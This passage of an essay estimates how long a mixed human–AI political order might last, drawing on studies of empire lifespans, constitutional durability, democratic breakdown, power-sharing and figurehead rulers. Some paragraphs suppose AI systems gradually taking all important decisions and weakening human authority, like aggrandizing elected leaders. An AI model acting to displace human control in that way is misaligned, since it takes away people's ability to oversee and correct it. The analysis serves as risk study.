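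In 2011, Samuel Arbesman analyzed the lifespans of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. The lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 0.45% a year.

At that rate, about 40% of empires reach the age of 200. Their average remaining lifespan at that age is 220 years, the same as for a new empire. A 200-year-old empire has a 63% chance of lasting another century and an even chance of lasting another 152 years.

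Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 polities, the oldest from the third millennium BCE. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and their median was 210, close to the 207-year median of an exponential distribution with the same mean. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a theoretical curve, gave a p-value of 0.71, meaning that random samples from an exponential distribution would show a gap at least this large 71% of the time. The test was lenient because Ciliberti estimated the curve's mean from the same data, but the fit is still close.

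Centuries of experience do not make an empire safer, and Ciliberti suggests this is because its rivals gain experience too. An empire may have to keep adapting just to hold its position, which biologists call the Red Queen effect.

Ciliberti also tracked the size of each polity, measured roughly by how many modern countries it covered. On average, those that lasted less than three centuries grew to about one and a half times their initial size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived ones shrank during the last fifth of their lives. Most empires therefore showed little territorial sign of their coming end, much like a metastable state before a large shock.

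### A risk that rises for two centuries

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found a different pattern using two databases. MOROS (Mortality of States) supplied 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and Seshat, which archaeologists and historians curate, supplied 291 polities.

They used survival analysis, which demographers apply to human lifespans, to estimate how a state's risk of ending changes as it ages. In both databases, the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed roughly constant. A person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, while some states have lasted for millennia.

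The pattern appeared in Europe, the Americas and China. The BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) reports that it also held when the team left out dynasties, which often end when a family dies out or quarrels over the succession. Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS, so the agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

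A made-up example shows how this differs from Arbesman's result. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2% a year, climbs steadily to 0.6% at age 200 and stays there. The mean lifespan is 222 years, almost the same as Arbesman's, but a new state has a 74% chance of lasting a century and a 200-year-old one has only a 55% chance of lasting another.

Arbesman's sample of 41 empires was too small to detect a difference like this. The survival curves for the two cases are never more than 11 percentage points apart. At the usual 5% significance level, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can reject a constant hazard only if the gap is at least about 21 points with 41 empires, about 10 with 168 polities, or about 8 with 324. So Arbesman's finding is compatible with some ageing, while Ciliberti's finding conflicts more with that of Scheffer and colleagues.

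*Why civilizations collapse* (2024) proposes several slow processes that could make states more fragile. Deforestation, soil erosion and salt build-up can reduce harvests while the population grows, and crowding can spread disease. Wealth tends to collect in a small elite, which may become corrupt and make decisions that benefit itself. As more people seek to join the elite and real wages fall, civil strife becomes more likely. Running an increasingly complex society also uses up resources.

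Each of these would lower the barrier, so a drought that a young state would survive could end an old one. Tim Kohler, one of the team, makes this point in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, saying that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers". Lifespans alone cannot show which of the proposed processes matter, or whether the barrier fell at all. Records of how societies recovered from shocks are more direct evidence. Like the Pueblo societies described earlier, Neolithic farmers in Europe recovered more slowly from shocks just before their societies collapsed.

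### A simulated clock

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) simulates one way internal pressure could build up. The model divides Africa and Eurasia into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres, where farming states expand, fight and split between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Farmers in each state support a smaller elite of warriors. Conquest provides land for new warriors, but the elite keeps growing even after mountains, rivals or the difficulty of supplying distant armies eventually stop the expansion. When the elite reaches 85% of what the land in some region can support, the state splits in two and the halves go to war.

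In the model, the first states on open plains last about 500 years. Their successors last about 200 because they inherit a larger population. At the model's birth rate, with no conquest or migration, an elite takes about 500 years to grow from 0.7% to 85% of the limit, and about 200 years to grow from 28% to 85%.

Only 30% of the simulated states end in an internal crisis, because other states annex the rest first. But the largest empires all end in an internal crisis, because no rival is strong enough to conquer them. Very large states therefore do not last especially long. A mixed human–AI order that covered the whole world would have no outside rivals at all, so its lifetime would depend even more on internal pressures.

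Bennett's model accounts for 73% of the variation in where large states existed over the 3,000 years. However, Bennett chose several of the model's settings to match the historical record, and the 200-year figure depends on the assumed birth rate and the 85% threshold. The simulation shows that a slow internal process can produce lifespans of this length, but not that it did so in real states.

### What counts as an end

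In China, the lifespan depends on whether one counts reigns, dynasties or the imperial system. In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood found that emperors' reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. Dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, and the imperial system lasted more than 2,100 years.

Researchers have defined the lifespan of a state in different ways. Ciliberti's database treats each Chinese dynasty as a separate polity but counts Rome and Byzantium as one. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), an ending can be a full collapse, a coup that replaces the ruling dynasty, or a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* measures how long polities stayed above half their peak size.

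Historians may disagree about when a state ended. Byzantium's end could be dated to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, to 1204, when crusaders sacked the city, or to the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its territory to the caliphates. Scheffer and colleagues therefore used both early and late estimates for each state.

Partly as a result, average lifespans differ widely between sources. The average is about 201 years in a database of historical crises, 220 for Arbesman's empires and 298 for Ciliberti's. Open Forum's *Goliath's curse* reports that Kemp, in a later book, puts it at about 326.

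The results also depend on which states are included. Two of Ciliberti's polities, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in India, lasted around 2,000 years, and without them the mean lifespan falls from 298 to 277 years. Kemp left out Elam and Venice, which lasted more than a thousand years, because it was unclear whether they qualified as states or when they began and ended. Leaving out such long-lived polities makes old states look more fragile than they were.

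### States missing from the record

Short-lived states are easy to miss because they leave fewer buildings and documents. Kemp's criteria could exclude more of them, since a state had to have institutions that didn't depend on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might not qualify.

These gaps make young states look safer than they were. Suppose every state had a constant hazard of 0.45% a year, but historians missed half of those that ended within fifty years. The recorded hazard would be 0.24% a year for the first fifty years and 0.45% after that, so states would seem to become more likely to end as they got older, even though they did not. This could explain part of the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found. It is less likely to explain all of it, because the rise continues for two centuries and historians are much less likely to miss a state that lasted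 150 years.

Modern records, which miss fewer short-lived cases, sometimes show that the early years are risky rather than safe. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in some countries the risk of political change started high, settled at a constant level and later rose again.

### Mixtures of fragile and robust states

A group's average hazard can change even if no member's hazard does. Suppose half of a set of states have a hazard of 1% a year and the other half 0.1%. The average starts at 0.55%. After 200 years, most of the high-hazard states have ended, 86% of the survivors are low-hazard states, and the average has fallen to 0.23%. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that states become more stable with experience.

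A mixture can also hide ageing. Demographers describe a population in which everyone's hazard rises exponentially with age but some individuals are permanently frailer than others. Suppose a state's hazard at age t is z × a × e^(bt), where z is its frailty, a is the initial hazard of a state of average frailty, and b is the rate at which the hazard grows. If frailty follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance γ, the average hazard among the survivors is

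a × e^(bt) / [1 + (γa/b) × (e^(bt) − 1)].

If this average starts below b/γ, it never rises above that level, however old the states become. The table shows what happens if a is 0.2% a year, the hazard doubles every century and γ is 1.

| Age | Hazard of a state of average frailty | Average hazard among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 200 years | 0.8% | 0.43% |
| 400 years | 3.2% | 0.60% |
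| 600 years | 12.8% | 0.67% |

The last column rises and then levels off, somewhat like the data of Scheffer and colleagues, even though every state in the example keeps ageing. The plateau in their data therefore doesn't prove that old states stop becoming more fragile. Lifespans alone cannot show whether they stop, but repeated measurements of the same state could, for example of how quickly it recovers from bad harvests.

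Differences between data sets may also explain why other researchers have found different patterns. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which implies a hazard that eventually falls with age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found a constant hazard in data that Kemp had gathered. With so few cases and such varied definitions, a hazard that doubles or triples over two centuries is hard to distinguish from a constant one. None of the larger studies supports a hazard that keeps rising as steeply as the human risk of death does with age.

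### Does age predict remaining life?

In 1969 the astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott used no information about Germany or the Cold War. He assumed that his visit came at a random point in the wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half. In that case, the wall's remaining life would be between one third and three times its age at the time of his visit.

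By the same reasoning, there is a 95% probability that the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. A 200-year-old state would have between 5 and 7,800 years left. The chance that something of age t₀ lasts at least another t years is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the median remaining life equals the present age.

This is one form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. It holds for books, for example, if those that have been in print longer tend to stay in print longer. The table compares Gott's rule with a constant hazard, using Arbesman's rate, and a rising hazard, using the earlier made-up example.

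| Present age | Chance of lasting another century: constant hazard | Hazard that rises for 200 years | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 63% | 71% | 17% |
| 200 years | 63% | 55% | 67% |
| 500 years | 63% | 55% | 83% |

The forecasts differ most for young states, and any mixed order would be young at first. If it survived its first year, Gott's rule would give it an even chance of ending in its second. But the rule assumes that people make the forecast at a random moment in an arrangement's life. People would probably start making forecasts about a mixed order on its first day, so the assumption would fail early on, when the rule predicts the shortest remaining life.

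In two tests, the 95% ranges given by Gott's rule contained the actual outcomes about as often as expected. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) reports that Gott applied the rule to the 44 plays running on Broadway on one day in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their 95% ranges. Of the 313 world leaders in power on that same day, 94% left office within their ranges, assuming that the few still in power would not rule past the age of 100.

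These successes show that the ranges are wide enough, but not that the rule is precise. Ord points out that the rule would be right on average even for human lifespans. If, in every year of each person's life, someone estimated that the person would live as many more years as they already had, half the estimates would be too low and half too high. But the rule would give a ten-year-old ten more years and an eighty-year-old eighty more. When we know how long similar things last, as we do with people, we can use that to make much better estimates.

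### What survival reveals about an unknown risk

As in the earlier example of the three safeguards, survival can be evidence of a low hazard even if age has no effect on robustness. Suppose a new kind of order has a constant hazard, but nobody knows whether it is close to zero or as high as 10% a year, and every value in between seems equally likely. Ord shows that the probability of surviving for t years is then

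(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt),

where K is the highest possible hazard, here 10%. At the start, the expected hazard is 5% a year. After fifty years of survival, it is about 2%, and the chance of lasting another fifty years has risen from 20% to 50%, although the order itself is no safer than before.

Even if an order's risk of ending rises with age, an old order still has a longer expected future than a young one, provided the risk rises in proportion to age and the rate is unknown. This advantage disappears if the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in people. It also fades once an order is old enough if we know that the risk cannot be below some minimum.

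Ord also discusses a mechanism proposed by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which something's robustness rises and falls at random and it ends when its robustness drops below a threshold. The median remaining life is then three times the present age. Older things tend to last longer because their robustness has probably drifted away from the threshold, though it could still fall back.

In the larger studies of premodern states, the hazard (the chance that a surviving state ends in a given year) stays constant or rises with age. As a group, then, these states show no Lindy effect, in which those that have lasted longer can be expected to last longer still. We would be much less certain of the hazard for a mixed human–AI order, so we would learn more from seeing it survive its first decades. But this holds only while conditions stay much the same, and would fail if the hazard rose as AI came to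 depend less on people.

### An order with no past cases

When a state ended, power usually passed to other people, so the end of a state is a different kind of event from the end of a mixed human–AI order. Chinese dynasties fell repeatedly while the imperial system continued, and a mixed order could likewise survive the fall of many governments. It could also end without any government falling, if officials kept their titles while AI systems came to make all the important decisions.

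Premodern states also faced different pressures than human–AI arrangements would. Their rivals had roughly similar abilities, and farmers and soldiers remained useful to whoever ruled next. Their history therefore cannot show how quickly an order ends once the powerful no longer need the population.

Historical lifespans can still give a rough estimate of the ordinary political risks that a mixed order would share with earlier states, such as civil war and conquest. If the yearly risk is constant, average lifespans of 200 to 330 years imply about a 0.3–0.5% chance of ending each year. If a mixed order faced no other risks, and would end when its political institutions fell, it would have an 86–91% chance of lasting thirty years and a 61–74% chance of lasting a century.

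Risks specific to AI would add to these ordinary political risks. If they added 3% a year, they would account for nearly all of the danger. The mean lifetime would be 33 years with the AI risks alone and 29 to 30 years with the ordinary political risks included. If they added only 0.1% a year, the ordinary political risks would matter most, reducing the mean lifetime from 1,000 years to between 170 and 250.

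## How long constitutions, regimes and organisations have lasted

Most empires grew through conquest and inheritance, so their lifespans are a poor guide to what careful design can achieve. Constitutions, peace settlements and companies have founders who choose the rules, and researchers can compare the rules of long-lived and short-lived ones. People drafting a settlement between humans and AI would face some of the same choices, such as how hard it should be to amend.

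### National constitutions

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traces the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. In the study, a constitution lasts from its adoption until the state replaces or formally suspends it. Changes made through the constitution's own amendment procedure do not count as an end. Of the 792 constitutions, states had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

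Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted 17 years on average and that half ended by the age of 18. Their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the half-life at 19 years. If the risk of ending were constant, a half-life of 18 years would mean a 3.9% chance of ending each year, roughly ten times the figure for premodern states. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The average lifespan fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 afterwards, and the decline remains after allowing for wars, coups and differences between countries.

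About 7% of constitutions end before the age of two. For those that survive, the risk of ending peaks at around ages 10 and 35 and does not clearly fall until they approach 50. Between a fifth and a quarter of constitutions reach 50, too few to show how the risk changes after that. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, found that only 14 of more than 900 had reached the age of 100, although most of the others were too recent to have done so. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* extends the data to 2025, adding four new constitutions and 74 amendments, but gives no new estimate of the typical lifespan.

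### Inclusion, flexibility and specificity

Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can respect the limits, change them by amendment or a friendly court ruling, or throw the constitution out. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina secured amendments that let them run again, and their countries' constitutions survived.

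The leader's choice depends partly on who would resist. Citizens and rival politicians can stop a leader if they act together, but anyone who resists alone is likely to suffer for it. A written rule clarifies what counts as a violation, so each person has more reason to expect others to act. Elkins and colleagues therefore expected constitutions to last longer if many groups had helped to write or approve them (inclusion). They expected the same of constitutions that were easy to adapt (flexibility), because a leader who can amend a limit does not have to abolish the whole document.

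Flexibility had the largest effect. Elkins and colleagues measured it by estimating how likely a constitution was to be amended in a typical year, given its amendment rules. A constitution one standard deviation more flexible than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation less flexible than average. These figures correspond to average hazards of about 0.7% and 4% a year. The table gives some of their other estimates.

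| Feature or event | Estimated change in the hazard |
|---|---|
| Courts can review whether laws are constitutional | 43% lower |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 12% higher |
| Defeat in war | 52% higher |
| Coup in the same year or the previous two | 121% higher |

The evidence that inclusion helps constitutions last was weaker. Constitutions that voters or an elected convention had approved lasted longer in democracies but not in autocracies, where such votes confer little legitimacy.

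Of the three features, specificity, meaning the amount of detail, has the least secure link to endurance. Elkins and colleagues had predicted that long, detailed constitutions would end sooner because they constrain leaders in more ways, but they found the opposite. Ginsburg and Melton explain that detail shows the parties were able to agree, gives clear guidance in a crisis and lets interest groups secure promises they will later defend. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result, so the same data cannot test it. The US Constitution, the oldest still in force, also has little of any of the three features. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, who was still smoking at 117 and lived to 122.

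A constitution can outlast the balance of power it was written to protect. Norway's dates from 1814, and parliament can amend it by a two-thirds vote after an intervening election. Parliament has done so in 67 different years, and the amendments helped to turn a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system. The constitution survived partly because it allowed power to move from the king to parliament. A flexible settlement between humans and AI could likewise remain in force while humans lost their power under it. Norway's constitution forbids amendments that contradict its basic principles, and a similar ban could protect human authority in a settlement with AI, but only while someone could enforce it.

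A regime can also outlast its constitutions. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, and Elkins and colleagues describe its regime as authoritarian throughout. Worldwide, only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime.

### Democracies that might never end

How long regimes last is more relevant to a mixed human–AI order than how long constitutions last, because regimes concern who actually holds power. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by Adam Przeworski and three co-authors, followed 101 democracies and 123 dictatorships in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. A democracy's chance of survival depended strongly on income, measured in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

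| Income per person | Chance that a democracy ends in a given year | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 12% | 8.5 years |
| $1,000–2,000 | 6% | 16 years |
| $2,000–4,000 | 3% | 33 years |
| $4,000–6,000 | 1% | 100 years |

Przeworski and Limongi, in *Modernization* (1997), found that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055. They counted 736 years of democratic rule above that level. This is strong evidence that the risk of breakdown is low, but it doesn't show that these democracies are permanent. If the true risk were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no breakdowns in 736 years, and democracies would last 250 years on average.

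Turkey later weakened the case for a safe income threshold. Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* points out that Turkey was below the threshold during its coups of 1960, 1971 and 1980, but was richer when President Erdoğan moved it towards autocracy. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, treats Turkey as one of a few outliers and concludes that rich democracies remain very likely to survive.

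Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, allowed for the possibility that some democracies face almost no risk while others remain fragile. Nobody can observe directly which group a democracy belongs to, so the model estimates the probability from its characteristics and from how long similar democracies have lasted. If a share π of democracies are consolidated, meaning practically safe, and the rest have a constant hazard h, the fraction still standing after t years is

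π + (1 − π) × e^(−ht).

Suppose 40% of democracies (π) could last indefinitely and the rest end at a rate of 8% a year (h). Half of all democracies would end within about 22 years, and those that ended would have lasted 12.5 years on average. Someone who studied only the failures would conclude that democracies are short-lived. The 17-year average for constitutions could hide a similar long-lasting group. An average lifetime would then be a poor forecast for an order that mixes safe and fragile arrangements, because it would describe neither kind.

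Svolik found that poverty, a presidential system and a history of military rule made a democracy less likely to consolidate, but that among democracies that had not consolidated, only recessions affected when they broke down. In the terms used earlier, the first three conditions affect the barrier and recessions are part of the noise. The model cannot be used to prove that any democracy is permanently safe, because a very small hazard and a hazard of zero look alike over a few decades.

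*Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) examines whether a democracy becomes safer at some point in its life. Svolik (2014) summarises the results in *The hunt for stable democracy*, reporting that the yearly risk of breakdown falls from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after roughly two decades. This improvement comes from a decline in military coups, which caused 55 of the 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Another 27 were takeovers by elected leaders who abolished or manipulated elections, and the risk of these takeovers did not fall with age.

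*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) reports that elected leaders are now the main threat to democracies, and finds more erosion of democracy where inequality is higher. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) compares countries whose leaders tried to concentrate power, and finds that where democracy survived, the leader had usually made a serious mistake, such as a major policy blunder. These findings are discouraging for a mixed human–AI order, because AI systems that already held lawful authority would be in a position like that of elected leaders, and more capable systems would probably make fewer mistakes.

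Hybrid regimes, which mix democracy and autocracy, kept roughly the same institutions for about five years on average in *Cliophysics*, compared with about ten for democracies or autocracies. Of the 48 African countries, 11 had the U-shaped hazard described earlier, and in about half the hazard rose and then fell. The averages rest on 295 regimes, or about six per country if all were African, so the shape of any one country's curve is uncertain. Brownlee (2009) cites research showing that some hybrid regimes of the 1990s, such as Taiwan, became democracies, some, such as Belarus, became more authoritarian, and others stayed much as they were.

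### Power-sharing after civil wars

Peace settlements resemble a mixed order in that they divide power between parties able to harm each other. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was more likely to last when the settlement divided power in several ways, across government offices, territory, the armed forces and economic resources.

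Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson (2008) studied which promises the parties kept. They found that peace lasted longer where the parties had carried out agreements to share military power or territory, while sharing government offices made no clear difference. They argue that military and territorial concessions require the parties to give up a lot, so making them shows commitment. Such concessions also leave each side with something it can use if the other breaks the deal, whereas a government can quickly dismiss a minister.

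Outside guarantors can help too. Barbara Walter argued that many settlements fail because fighters who disarm have no protection if the other side cheats. She found that settlements were much more likely to succeed when an outside power promised to protect both sides. Page Fortna found that peacekeepers reduce the risk of renewed war by more than half.

But guarantors can take sides. Cyprus's 1960 constitution reserved 30% of parliamentary seats and 40% of army posts for Turkish Cypriots, who made up about 18% of the population. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the arrangement, but it broke down after just over three years, with Greece and Turkey backing opposite communities. A mixed human–AI order that covered the whole world would have no outside guarantor.

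A power-sharing agreement with fixed shares can become unstable as the parties' relative strength changes. Lebanon's National Pact of 1943, which lasted 32 years, gave Christians six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims, based on a 1932 census. The Muslim share of the population then grew, but the ratio stayed the same. Civil war broke out in 1975, partly over this imbalance and partly over the presence of Palestinian armed groups. The peace agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. If AI systems grew stronger every year, an agreement with fixed shares would face the same pressure much sooner.

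Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to alternate the presidency and divide other offices equally for 16 years from 1958. They kept to the agreement and did not return to war with each other, although guerrilla groups outside the deal kept fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation with a known end date unravels. Cooperation may have lasted in Colombia because both parties expected to keep winning elections after the deal expired.

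### Power-sharing inside autocracies

Dictators share power with allies who could overthrow them. Svolik found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. The threat of a coup gives allies leverage, which shrinks as the leader gains control over the army and appointments. The leader can then take back what the allies received.

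Barbara Geddes (1999) found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. Beatriz Magaloni argued that a party makes a dictator's promises more credible if the party, rather than the leader, controls promotion. Ambitious politicians can then wait their turn instead of plotting. Mexico's ruling party held power for 71 years, and from the 1930s each president left after a single six-year term.

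Many ruling parties are much weaker than Mexico's was. Anne Meng found that most ruling parties in African autocracies did not stay in power long after their founding leader left. Leaders' allies were better protected when they held posts such as vice-president or defence minister, which gave them the means to challenge the leader. This fits what Jarstad and Nilsson found after civil wars. An office protects its holder more if it comes with control over soldiers or the succession. For a mixed order, the equivalent would be human control over something AI systems need, such as electricity, rather than seats on a committee that advises them.

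### Firms, universities and religious orders

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and dead when it stopped reporting them. The half-life was about ten years in every business sector. A company's risk of dying hardly depended on its age, though it was slightly lower in the first few years.

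Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations for only 8%. If companies ended only through bankruptcy or liquidation, at the same rate, their half-life would be about 125 years. This is an upper estimate because some of the companies that disappeared for other or unknown reasons had probably failed too.

Daepp and colleagues calculate that, at a constant hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would survive for a century and none would survive for two. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years, so at least a few must face a much lower hazard. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, lasted until 2006.

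Universities and religious orders have lasted far longer. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that existed by 1520 and survive in recognisable form, about 70 of them universities. His list leaves out the many institutions that closed, but Katja Rost, Emil Inauen and colleagues (2010) examined every Benedictine abbey that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The abbeys lasted almost 500 years on average, and only a quarter closed because of internal failures such as mismanagement. The researchers attribute this to careful selection of members, shared values and the monks' right to elect their abbot and take part in decisions.

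The abbeys' legal position may have been just as important. Nobody could buy an abbey and merge it with a competitor, and its land provided an income whether or not outsiders valued its work. This protection lasted only as long as rulers respected it, and good internal government gave the abbeys no means of resisting the state. Henry VIII closed some 800 religious houses in England and Wales between 1536 and 1540, and German rulers closed most of the remaining Bavarian monasteries around 1803.

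### The Roman Republic

The Greek historian Polybius, who lived in Rome in the second century BCE, described the Republic as a mixture of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy. Two consuls commanded the armies, the Senate controlled public money, and assemblies of citizens passed laws and chose officials. Each branch depended on the others. A consul could not supply an army without the Senate's support, and the people had to approve any peace treaty. Polybius thought this mixture slowed political decay but could not prevent it, and he predicted that wealth and ambition would eventually bring the Republic down.

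Ordinary citizens had gained their share of power because Rome needed them as soldiers. According to tradition, in 494 BCE they protested against debt by leaving the city and refusing to fight. In response, the aristocrats let them elect tribunes, who could block the acts of other officials. The citizens swore to kill anyone who harmed a tribune. Over the next two centuries they won the right to serve as consuls and, in 287 BCE, to pass laws that bound everyone.

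Short terms and shared offices helped to keep the balance. Consuls served for one year, and each could veto the other. But as Rome conquered territory overseas, commanders stayed with their armies for years and grew rich from plunder, which made them less dependent on the Senate. Commanders also recruited more landless men, who relied on them for farms after leaving the army. Ancient writers attributed this change to Gaius Marius in 107 BCE, though historians now think it was more gradual.

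Roman citizens could once protect their rights by refusing to serve in the army, but a general with loyal troops did not need the citizens' consent. In 133 BCE, a group of senators and their followers killed the tribune Tiberius Gracchus, who had tried to redistribute land. In 88 BCE, the consul Sulla marched on Rome after an assembly transferred his command to Marius. By 27 BCE, Augustus was in control, although the consuls, tribunes and Senate remained.

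The rules had worked for centuries while each group needed the others, and more than a hundred years passed between the killing of Gracchus and the rule of Augustus. This supports the argument that a mixed order depends on mutual need, and suggests that institutions can delay its end after that need has weakened. But this is only one case, and historians also stress slavery, land shortages and the difficulty of governing an empire with the institutions of a city.

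### Did the design make the difference?

Some designs may look durable only because they were more common in calm places. Suppose half of all countries are calm, with constitutions ending at a rate of 1% a year, and half are turbulent, with a rate of 5%. If 80% of calm countries and 20% of turbulent ones choose flexible constitutions, 50% of flexible constitutions will reach age 50 but only 19% of rigid ones, even if flexibility has no effect.

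Elkins and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing for each country's wealth, ethnic diversity, level of democracy and age. They could not measure trust between the parties, which could both make the parties willing to accept easy amendment and keep the peace. Norway is some evidence against the idea that calm explains everything. Its founders wrote their constitution while Sweden was preparing to take over the country, and Ginsburg and Melton note that only two of the 37 constitutions written between 1789 and 1814 survive.

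Przeworski and his co-authors found that parliamentary democracies lasted about three times as long as presidential ones. José Antonio Cheibub, one of the co-authors, later argued that countries with a history of military rule were more likely to have presidents, and that this history, much more than presidential government itself, made their democracies fragile.

The link between income and democracy raises the same doubt. In *Income and Democracy* (2009), Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between countries. The relationship then disappeared, which suggests that older historical causes made some countries both rich and democratic. Other economists have challenged this result using data from longer periods.

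Selection can also hide a real effect. Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep, so a simple comparison makes them look less useful than they are. Meng found that dictators were more likely to share power when they were weak, which could make power-sharing look worse than it is.

Arrangements that outsiders impose are a useful check because domestic politics had less influence on their design. Elkins and colleagues identified 42 constitutions adopted during or soon after a foreign occupation, and found no clear sign that they were shorter-lived than others. Japan's, which American officials drafted in 1946, is still in force and has never been amended. The sample is small, and many of these countries also received foreign troops or aid that could have kept the constitution in force.

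## Groups that kept a place after losing the power behind it

The Roman Senate went on meeting for about six centuries after Augustus took control. Many other groups have kept a title, an income or a veto after the people in charge stopped depending on them for soldiers, taxes or labour. These groups are the closest historical parallel to humans in a world where AI no longer depends on human work. Some lasted far longer than a typical constitution, though most had little real power by the end.

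| Group | What it kept | What it lost | Time in this position | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's emperors under the shoguns | Title, rites, formal appointments | Army, government, most land and taxes | 1185–1868 (683 years) | The last shogun's opponents overthrew him in the emperor's name |
| Merovingian kings under the mayors of the palace | Title, throne, one estate | Army, treasury, government | 687–751 (64 years) | The mayor took the crown |
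| Abbasid caliphs under the Buyids | Title, religious role, an income | Army, government, most land | 945–1055 (110 years) | New conquerors removed the Buyids and kept the caliph |
| Mughal emperors and the East India Company | Title, palace, a pension | Taxes, army, finally Delhi itself | 1765–1857 (92 years) | The British deposed the emperor after a revolt |
| Britain's hereditary peers | Seats in parliament, power to delay laws | Their veto | 1911–1999 (88 years) | Parliament removed most of them |

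### Rulers in name

In 1185 the Japanese warrior Minamoto no Yoritomo defeated his main rivals, and in 1192 the imperial court made him shogun. Engelsberg Ideas' *A global history of power* notes that the title had once been a temporary commission for generals. For most of the next seven centuries, warriors governed while emperors performed rites, awarded court ranks and formally appointed each shogun. During much of the thirteenth century the shogun was a figurehead too, and regents from the Hōjō family ruled in his name.

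The Japanese emperors' position was secure but not always comfortable. Go-Kashiwabara became emperor in 1500, but the court could not afford his enthronement ceremony until 1521. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gave the court an income and issued a law in 1615 that required the emperor to devote himself to scholarship and poetry. Members of the imperial family twice tried to regain power by force. The retired emperor Go-Toba lost a war against the shogunate in 1221 and went into exile. Go-Daigo regained power in 1333 with the help of discontented warriors, but one of them drove him out three years later. Both times, the victors left the throne in place and gave it to another member of the family.

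The Merovingians were kings of the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany. By 687 the mayor of the palace, originally the chief official of the court, controlled the army and the government. Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, describes a long-haired king who gave ambassadors the answers his officials had dictated, owned a single small estate and travelled in an ox cart. Einhard was a courtier of the dynasty that replaced the Merovingians, so he had reason to make them look useless. Court records show that Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, could still decide cases against the mayor's relatives. His successors were weaker, and in 751 the mayor Pepin sent the last of them to a monastery and became king.

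The Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad claimed to lead all Muslims. In 945 the Buyids, an Iranian family of military commanders, took the city, and they soon replaced the caliph with his cousin al-Muti'. They divided the crown lands among their army and paid al-Muti' 2,000 silver coins a day, and later they also gave him some estates. He kept a formal role in appointing judges, and for two years he refused to confirm a chief judge who had paid the Buyids for the post.

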